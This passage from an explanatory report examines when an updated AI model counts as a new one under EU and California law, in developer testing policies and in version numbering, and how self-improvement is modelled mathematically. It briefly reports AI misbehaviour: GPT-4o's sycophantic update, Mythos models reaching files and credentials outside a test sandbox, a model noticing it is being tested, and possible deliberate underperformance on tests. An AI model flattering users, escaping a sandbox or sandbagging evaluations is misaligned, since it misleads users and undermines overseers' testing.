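But Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, so under this criterion they would be one model, despite having different makers and uses. A developer can also average the weights of two models to make a third, which then has two parents, like some agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine. And in *distillation*, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers, which can pass on many of the other model's abilities without copying any weights.

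### The same purpose or risk

Some regulators care more about how a system is used than how it is built. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose employees or treat patients. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the law's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. These rules are due to apply from late 2027 or 2028.

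CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. The retailer later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification, and the new purpose would matter even if the weights had stayed the same.

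Routine changes are harder to classify. The retailer might regularly retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could make it slightly better for some groups and worse for others. The retailer might also lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether changes like these create a new system depends largely on which changes the original assessment covered. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

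The criterion can also miss a change in risk when several systems work together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk from surgery. Two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to set the sensitivity of ward alarms. The vendor updates the first system as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But suppose it now labels 10 percent of patients high-risk instead of 20 percent. Many patients who would have had sensitive alarms now have less sensitive ones, although nobody has changed the alarm system. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination may be more dangerous.

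General-purpose models fit even less well, because they have no single intended purpose to compare with a later one. A company may give its whole staff a chatbot, and someone in personnel may start using it to compare job candidates. An AI agent with access to the company's records could take on such work without anyone choosing that use.

The AI Act allows for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that providers can do this for deep learning, since nobody can generally predict, before seeing new data, how training on it will change a model. They know of no technique that would reliably limit the change, and do not expect one soon.

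### How unnoticed changes add up

In practice, people often treat two versions as the same if they are nearly the same. This works for one comparison but not for a series. If A is identical to B, and B to C, then A is identical to C, but if each pair is only nearly the same, A and C may differ by twice as much. Someone who accepts each version as the same system because it is close to the previous one can end up accepting a version that is very different from the first.

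Tests make this worse, because they miss small differences. A common rule of thumb for the number of questions each version has to answer is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right and d is the change the tester wants to detect. The rule gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For a model that gets 70 percent right, the numbers are:

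| Change in accuracy | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 6 percentage points | 930 |
| 2 percentage points | 8,400 |
| 1 percentage point | 33,600 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 134,400 |

A test with 1,000 questions can reliably detect a change only if it is about six points or more. Suppose a developer uses such a test to compare each version with the one before, and each version is half a point worse. After 20 updates, accuracy has fallen from 70 to 60 percent, but each comparison had only about a 6 percent chance of showing a statistically significant change, hardly more than the 5 percent chance if nothing had changed. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, the 20 updates would take about four days.

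Developers can use fewer questions if they test both versions on the same set and look only at the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions differ in this way on 2 percent of questions, detecting a half-point change takes about 6,400 questions instead of 134,000. That is still a lot if each question is a long programming task.

Keeping an old version as a fixed baseline protects better against accumulated declines. In the same example, the 1,000-question test would probably detect the decline by the twelfth update, when accuracy had fallen six points below the baseline. The 20th version would almost certainly fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor compares each new Composer checkpoint with the previous one. They do not describe a comparison with a fixed baseline, though Cursor may well make one.

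Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring a model's distance from the baseline by adding up the absolute changes in each area of capability. If one update raises a model's mathematics level by 3 and the next raises its coding level by 4, the total distance is 7, the same as the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance would be 5, and the largest single change would be 4. The total distance equals the sum of the steps as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones. The researchers do not propose a limit beyond which a model counts as new, because they consider that a decision for policymakers.

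### New and modified models in EU law

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changed it. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model whatever its developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. If another company modifies it, the result can count as a new model, with that company as its provider.

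Under an earlier Commission proposal, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), the original developer's own modification could create a "distinct model" if it used enough computation. For the most powerful models, the threshold was about 3×10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used in training. Smaller modifications would have produced only new versions. The final text has no such threshold for the original developer. The Commission explains that developers work iteratively, with techniques such as merging weights, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

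When a changed model still counts as the same model, its developer must keep the documentation up to date. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, quotes the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories similarly promise to update their documentation for "updated versions of the same model". Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and this deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore improve an old model a great deal and apparently keep the later deadline, as long as it still counts as the same model.

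For other companies, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The European Commission's rough indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. In its answers to common questions, it says it expects companies to cross this limit only in exceptional circumstances.

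Cursor may be one of them. Cassano said the extra round of training Composer 2 to predict code was almost the scale of pretraining. If he meant the amount of computation, Cursor would be well over the one-third threshold and would probably count as the provider of a new model. All its later five-hour updates would then belong to that model.

The guidelines are less clear about a series of smaller modifications. Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, so that one third is 10^25. It then undergoes four modifications of 4×10^24 FLOP each. Each is 13 percent of the original, and together they come to 53 percent. The result depends on who makes them and how one counts:

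| Who modifies the model | What counts | New model? |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | All of it is the same lifecycle | No |
| One other company | Each modification separately (13%) | No |
| One other company | The running total (13, 27, 40, 53%) | Yes, at the third |
| One other company that cannot find out or estimate the original computation | Each modification against a substitute limit of 3.3×10^24 FLOP | Yes, at the first |
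| Four companies in turn | Each company's own share (13%) | No |

Neither the Commission's section on modifications nor its annex on counting computation includes a rule for adding up successive modifications. The annex requires developers to add computation from different stages to determine whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk, but the model in this example was above that level from the start. If a company compared each modification's computation with that of the model it had just modified instead of the original, the share would fall from 13 percent for the first modification to less than 10 percent for the fourth.

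A running total seems closer to the purpose of the rule, because a company could otherwise avoid it by dividing one large modification into several small ones. The Commission would have some room to take this view, because one third is only an indication, the test is whether the change is significant, and the guidelines require an assessment of each case. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means. But if four different companies each contribute 13 percent, a running total would still not determine which of them should be responsible for the result.

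The substitute limit has an odd effect too, because it is a third of 10^25 FLOP for any original model with systemic risk, whatever the size of its training run. In this example, a company that knows how much computation the original took may use three times as much to modify it as a company that does not.

Computation is also an unreliable guide to how much a model has changed, as the small updates with large effects show. The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Pacchiardi and colleagues note that storing weights at lower precision takes essentially no computation but can change a model's behaviour. They suggest measuring such effects for each common technique, for example by storing several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits and comparing their capability profiles with the originals. If the number of bits predicted the change well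 enough, a regulator could base a limit on it. They also warn that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so a given amount of computation may reduce a model's abilities far more than it could improve them.

### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore classify the same change differently, but the public can at least compare their criteria. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the reports, but they do not have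 to explain how they interpret the phrase.

The law is more exact about what makes a model a frontier model. The limit is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it four times with 3×10^24 each. The fourth round takes the total to 1.02×10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model although each round added only about 3 percent. The model in the European example would stay below the limit, at 4.6×10^25 after its four modifications.

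This treats accumulation more clearly than the EU's rule on modifications, but the total determines only whether the law covers a model. Once it does, the developer still has to judge whether the next change is substantial.

### When developers test again

AI companies have faced the same question in their safety policies. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model that had one. One trigger was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computation. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no better way to measure the combined effect of these improvements.

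The comparison with the last *assessed* model matters because small increases compound. Suppose each of ten versions has 15 percent more effective compute than the one before. No single step comes near a fourfold increase, but the tenth version has 4.05 times as much as the starting model and triggers an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version only with its predecessor, the series could have continued indefinitely without an assessment. Under its original framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

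Anthropic has since replaced its policy with one that relies on regular risk reports. Other recent rules also depend less on a fixed multiple of computation. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not already addressed by its safeguards. This includes small updates that turn out to be more capable than expected.

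The EU's Code of Practice combines several triggers. Developers of the most powerful models agree to run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example by time or training computation. They must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to believe their earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have changed what it can do. They must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

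### Versions, dates or measured capability

A rule tied to versions is easy to apply when a developer issues a few large releases a year. It works badly for a product like Composer, because an update every five hours could produce about 1,750 versions a year, and nobody could run weeks of expert testing on each. If only named releases counted, the developer could make the same changes without renaming the system and avoid the tests.

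A rule tied to time doesn't depend on names, and it catches changes too small to notice individually. But a fixed interval allows more change when progress speeds up. If tests are six months apart, a measure of capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.8 between them, compared with a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. A fixed interval can also waste effort on testing a model that has hardly changed.

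Rules based on measured capability come closest to what overseers want to know, but a developer must already have tested a model to know whether the rule requires more testing. Small changes are hard to distinguish from measurement noise, and a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. These rules would also miss some dangerous changes, because a model can become more willing to cause harm without becoming more capable.

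It is probably most practical to run cheap automatic tests on every version, including tests of harmful behaviour, and compare the results with a fixed baseline. The system would get a full assessment whenever the difference was large enough or a set time had passed. That time should be shorter the faster the system is improving.

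## What a version number records

Any rule that treats each new version as a new system depends on how developers choose version numbers. In ordinary software, many programmers follow a convention called *semantic versioning*, in which a number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. Developers raise the major number (2) after a change that could break other programs that rely on the software, the minor number (4) after adding features that don't break those programs, and the patch number (1) after fixing a bug. A program that works with version 2.4.1 should still work with 2.5.0, but may need changes for 3.0.0.

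The convention requires a published interface, which specifies what the software accepts and returns. The interface of a sorting function might specify that it takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. A new version could sort faster without breaking that interface, but not return the numbers in descending order. Users also come to rely on behaviour that no interface mentions. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, who observed that with enough users, every observable behaviour of the software will have somebody who depends on it.

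Almost everything useful about a language model falls outside its interface. A developer can specify the format, maximum length and price of a request, but not which questions the model will answer correctly. Suppose an old model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and a new one gets 750 by gaining 90 and losing 40. Most users would call that an improvement, but it is a breaking change for a company whose product needs those 40 answers. Nearly every update has some effect like this, so a developer who raised the major number for every breaking change would raise it almost every time. In practice, developers number models by their own judgement, and marketing presumably plays a part.

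Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes what changed in one small version step. The new model beat its predecessor on most capability tests, and on coding tasks it did at least as well for about half the cost. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. In semantic versioning, a step from 5 to 5.1 would mean that nothing users relied on had got worse.

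### One name, several sets of weights

A developer can also change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that in the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. Each update involved new training, but the model was still called GPT-4o.

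The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial in separate tests, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

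The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions its software puts before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again.

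OpenAI's automated tests and its trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even incremental updates, and concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The episode fits the evidence that small changes in training can have broad effects, though OpenAI does not say how much the weights changed.

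### One set of weights, two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by contrast, have different names but identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It gives vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in these areas. The two names therefore mark a difference in what users can do with the model, not in how capable its weights are. For each test, Anthropic notes which of the two it used.

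The next pair, released in November 2026, has the same arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A conversation with Fable 5.2 can therefore include text from a model with different weights and a lower version number.

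In early testing, Anthropic also recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A biologist whose questions had often triggered the old safeguards might find the new version much more useful, but part of that improvement would come from the change in safeguards rather than from the weights.

### A new name on another company's model

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, the name did not indicate that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor's use of the model was part of an authorised commercial partnership.

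Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation used to train Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, and the new name was reasonable even though it obscured the model's origin.

A version number is a poor guide to how two models are related. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. If it repeated the whole training recipe from that checkpoint, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* suggests, then Composer 2.5 is a sibling of Composer 2 rather than its descendant. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. If it calls that model Composer 3, the version number will have risen by 0.5 both times, but the new model will not share Composer 2.5's starting weights.

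Cursor's own benchmark does not establish how much Composer improved with each version. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* gives Composer 2 a score of 61.3 on CursorBench, which draws on real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. That was a 37 percent improvement over Composer 1.5. Composer 2.5 later scored 63.2, which looks like a much smaller gain, but CursorBench also has multiple versions, and the two scores may come from different ones.

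### Changed behaviour with the same weights

A model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that ran several Claude models in August and September 2025.

One fault initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers then raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

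The remaining fault was in the step that chooses the next token. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had noticed that this step sometimes excluded the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, fixed it and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

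The scaffold can have the same effect. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a series of complaints in the spring of 2026 to changes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. On 16 April it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. When Anthropic later tested that instruction on a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

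Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic completed the repairs in Claude Code version 2.1.116, and the models' names stayed the same throughout. Someone who wanted to reproduce a result from that month would need to know the model, the Claude Code version and the reasoning setting.

### Snapshots and the apparent decline of GPT-4

Developers partly solve this problem with *snapshots*, fixed checkpoints that customers can request by an exact name, often including a date. For example, gpt-4-0613 referred to the GPT-4 snapshot of 13 June 2023. A shorter name such as gpt-4 is an *alias*, which the developer can redirect from one snapshot to another. Companies that use the alias get updates automatically, including ones they might not want, while those that use a snapshot keep the same weights until the developer withdraws it. Faults like those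 at Anthropic can still change a snapshot's answers.

Snapshots let researchers compare a model with its earlier versions. In "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less intelligent.

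The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore have scored 100 percent by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without being able to tell primes from other numbers. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". By their account, the model's default guess had changed, but not its ability.

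Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added an equal number of non-primes. On this balanced set, accuracy fell from 84 percent for the earlier version, apparently better than chance, to 51 percent for the June version, which was no better than chance. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. This is still mostly a difference in habit, since a model may be able to do a calculation that it does not write out.

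The programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily remove the marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working. Under semantic versioning, this formatting change alone would have required a new major version number.

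### What a number is worth

To compare the gains between releases, it helps to have one scale for all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, so that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these values together from models' actual scores. On a test with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. Models far above 150 all score close to 100 percent, and models far below it all score close to zero, so harder or easier tests are needed to distinguish the models within each group. Combining tests in this way lets Epoch compare models released years apart that have few tests in common.

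The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and values can shift slightly when it adds new results. In theory, equal differences in score represent equally impressive gains. When Epoch introduced the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

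| Step in the name | Gain in points | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 24 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 17 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | about 9 | 8½ months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.2 | 7 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 | about 0.3 | 1 month |

By the five-point rule, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would multiply the time horizon by about 28, and the step from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 would lengthen it by about 4 percent. The version number rises by 0.1 in both of the last two rows, but one gain is about ten times the other.

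The smallest gain, 0.3 points from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4, could easily be noise, since Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.2 with an uncertainty range from 153.7 to 159.7. The gain also depends on which configuration of GPT-5.4 is compared. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful configuration released at the same time, scores 2.3 points above GPT-5.3 Codex.

The gain per month rose from about 0.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to 1.3 between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Progress might seem to have slowed if judged only by the numbering, because the gain per whole number fell from 24 points to 17. OpenAI was raising the number more often, and competition may be one reason. GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical model has kept it for about seven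 weeks.

A single index also hides large changes in particular abilities. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic also tested the models in more than 1,800 scenarios using a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to restrict what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Some of that fall may not carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did.

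A new version number can also mark a change that mainly lowers cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. For AI research, the saving might matter more than the higher score, because a laboratory could run about three times as many attempts on the same budget. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also beat GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost.

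### Numbered generations in forecasts

Stories about self-improving AI often use numbered systems. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-1, which helps build Agent-2, and so on. The scenario measures each system's contribution by how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

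The steps between version numbers are very unequal. Agent-1 initially makes this work 1.5 times as fast, and later versions of Agent-1 make it twice as fast. Agent-2 makes it three times as fast in January 2027, Agent-3 four times in March, and Agent-4 about 50 times in September. The multiplier rises by a third from Agent-2 to Agent-3, and more than twelvefold from Agent-3 to Agent-4. Much of that second rise happens while Agent-3 is still doing the work. By June, OpenBrain's human researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress.

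Agent-2 also has no finished version. OpenBrain keeps training it and updates its weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. Each update is a small round of self-improvement, because the improved model helps to make the next one. About sixty of these rounds fit between January and March, all under the name Agent-2. The names therefore label stages in the story but do not give the number of rounds.

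A forecast based on counting versions can be badly wrong if the release schedule changes. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every year, and a company releases one version a year. A forecaster might conclude that every new version will double the measure. If the company then starts to release monthly, with no change in the underlying rate, the forecaster would predict a 4,096-fold increase (2¹²) over the next year. The measure would still only double, with each monthly version about 6 percent better than the last.

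The number of releases can also be higher or lower than the number of rounds. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have different names, but no round separates them. If a company's research agents adopt a better scaffold and use it to find the next improvement, they complete a round even though the model's name stays the same. A company might also use an unreleased model for research and complete one or more rounds before the public sees a new version number.

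To count rounds of self-improvement, a forecaster needs to know when an improved system took over part of the research, how much it sped that research up, and how long the next improvement took. Release announcements rarely include all of this, but the system card for Mythos 5.1 includes some. In the card, Anthropic judges the model to be well below the company's human researchers and says that the model's effect on the speed of internal AI research is in line with current trends. These assessments are more relevant to self-improvement than the change in version number from 5 to 5.1.

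## The mathematics of improvement in steps and without steps

Mathematical models of self-improvement calculate capability over time from the gain in each round and the time the round takes. Some models treat improvement as continuous and others as a series of steps. This choice can determine whether capability becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*, or stays finite forever.

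In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI to become infinitely capable. A model with a singularity, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date, must therefore stop matching reality before that date. It may still describe the growth well until shortly before then, so it is useful to know what produces a singularity.

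### Growth without steps

The usual continuous model is

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling capability multiplies the rate of progress by 2^r.

Growth is slower than exponential if r is less than 1, exponential if r is 1, and faster than exponential if r is greater than 1. In the last case, A reaches infinity in a finite time. The table shows one example of each case, starting from A = 1 with k = 1.

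| Time | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

The result for r = 2 is easiest to derive by following 1/A instead of A. When A rises by a small amount dA, 1/A falls by dA/A². In this model dA = A²dt, so 1/A falls by exactly dt. It therefore starts at 1, falls at a constant rate of one per unit of time, and reaches zero at t = 1:

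1/A = 1 − t, so A = 1/(1 − t)

The doublings show the same thing. A goes from 1 to 2 in half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, from 4 to 8 in an eighth, and so on. The intervals add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. For any r above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the total is again finite.

Recent models take the exponent from the economics of research. In the version Ord describes, progress depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on how hard new ideas are to find:

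dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and A is its efficiency, the amount of work it does on a given computer. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling A then doubles L, and the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β. In that case the amount of AI labour explodes, but the AI need not become more intelligent.

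Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. An example is dA/dt = A ln A, where A is capability and ln is the natural logarithm. Capability then squares itself about every 0.69 units of time, however high it already is. Starting from 2.72, it reaches about 15 at time 1, 1,618 at time 2 and 528 million at time 3.

A general test covers all these cases. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb a small distance dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

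t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If A grows at a rate f(A) that is always positive, growth is singular, meaning A reaches infinity in finite time, when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value of A to infinity is finite. This integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A ln A.

In continuous models there is little room between exponential and singular growth, since dA/dt = A^1.01 is already singular. Ord nevertheless thinks that dA/dt = A ln A, which lies between them, is plausible. Growth would take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn from one another. Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting a technological singularity, also preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

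### The same growth in steps

The stepwise version of the model is

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the capability after n rounds, and each round adds f(A), where A is the capability at the start of that round. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. For any function f, the capability stays finite after any finite number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite number. If f(A) = e^A, the sequence runs 1, 3.7, 45, about 3 × 10^19, and then a finite number with more than 10^19 digits.

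If capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously at rate A², it becomes infinite at t = 1. If it instead grows in rounds that each last one unit of time and add A², capability at t = 1 is 2. Shorter rounds bring the result closer to the continuous curve. With rounds of length 0.1, each adding 0.1A², capability at t = 1 is about 6.1.

| Length of each round | Capability at t = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
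| 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 193 |
| No steps | infinite |

Steps of any fixed length therefore remove the singularity, but growth is still faster than exponential. An exponential process multiplies capability by the same factor in every round, while in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806 the factor rises from 2 to 3, 7 and 43. With rounds of length 0.1, capability is 6.1 at t = 1, about 16,000 at t = 1.5, and about 26 million one round later.

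Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is rare in continuous models but normal in stepwise ones, where any f that grows faster than in proportion to A produces it.

### When steps can still reach infinity

The stepwise equation counts rounds but does not give the time each one takes. Rounds might get shorter as AI improves, and then infinitely many could fit into a finite period. Ord allows for this with a *time-embedded difference equation*, which gives both the capability after each round and the date the round ends. Round n lasts for its generation time, T(n). Capability at any date is the level reached by the end of the last completed round.

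*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth in this model is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

To see why the two conditions are enough, suppose the generation times add up to four years, and choose any level of capability, such as a million. Because the gains have no upper limit, some round takes capability past a million for good. That round ends before the four years are over, because the rounds after it take up part of that time. The same argument works for any other level, so capability passes every finite level within four years.

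Both conditions are also necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds, each with a finite gain, have ended by any given date, so capability is still finite. If the gains add up to, say, 50, capability can never rise more than 50 above its starting level, even after infinitely many rounds.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme examples. In one, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. Yet the growth is not singular, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite total. It takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten units of time, but that number is finite, so capability is still finite at that point.

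In the other example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability. The times add up to about 100.6, while the total gain, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, grows without limit. The growth is therefore singular, even though each round adds less than the one before.

The examples also show that a forecaster can learn little about any particular date from the word "singular". The process without a singularity reaches its 620-digit number after about two units of time. The singular process has gained only about 69 after 50 units and about 516 after 100. Nearly all of its growth comes in the last fraction of a unit before the singularity, and until then it is by far the slower of the two. In practice, an observer also couldn't tell their generation times apart, since the hundredth round lasts 0.0100 units in one and 0.0095 in the other.

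### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually report how long a capability takes to double. Doubling time is convenient because it applies to smooth curves as well as to steps, but it combines the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capability after the round / capability before it)

A loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two.

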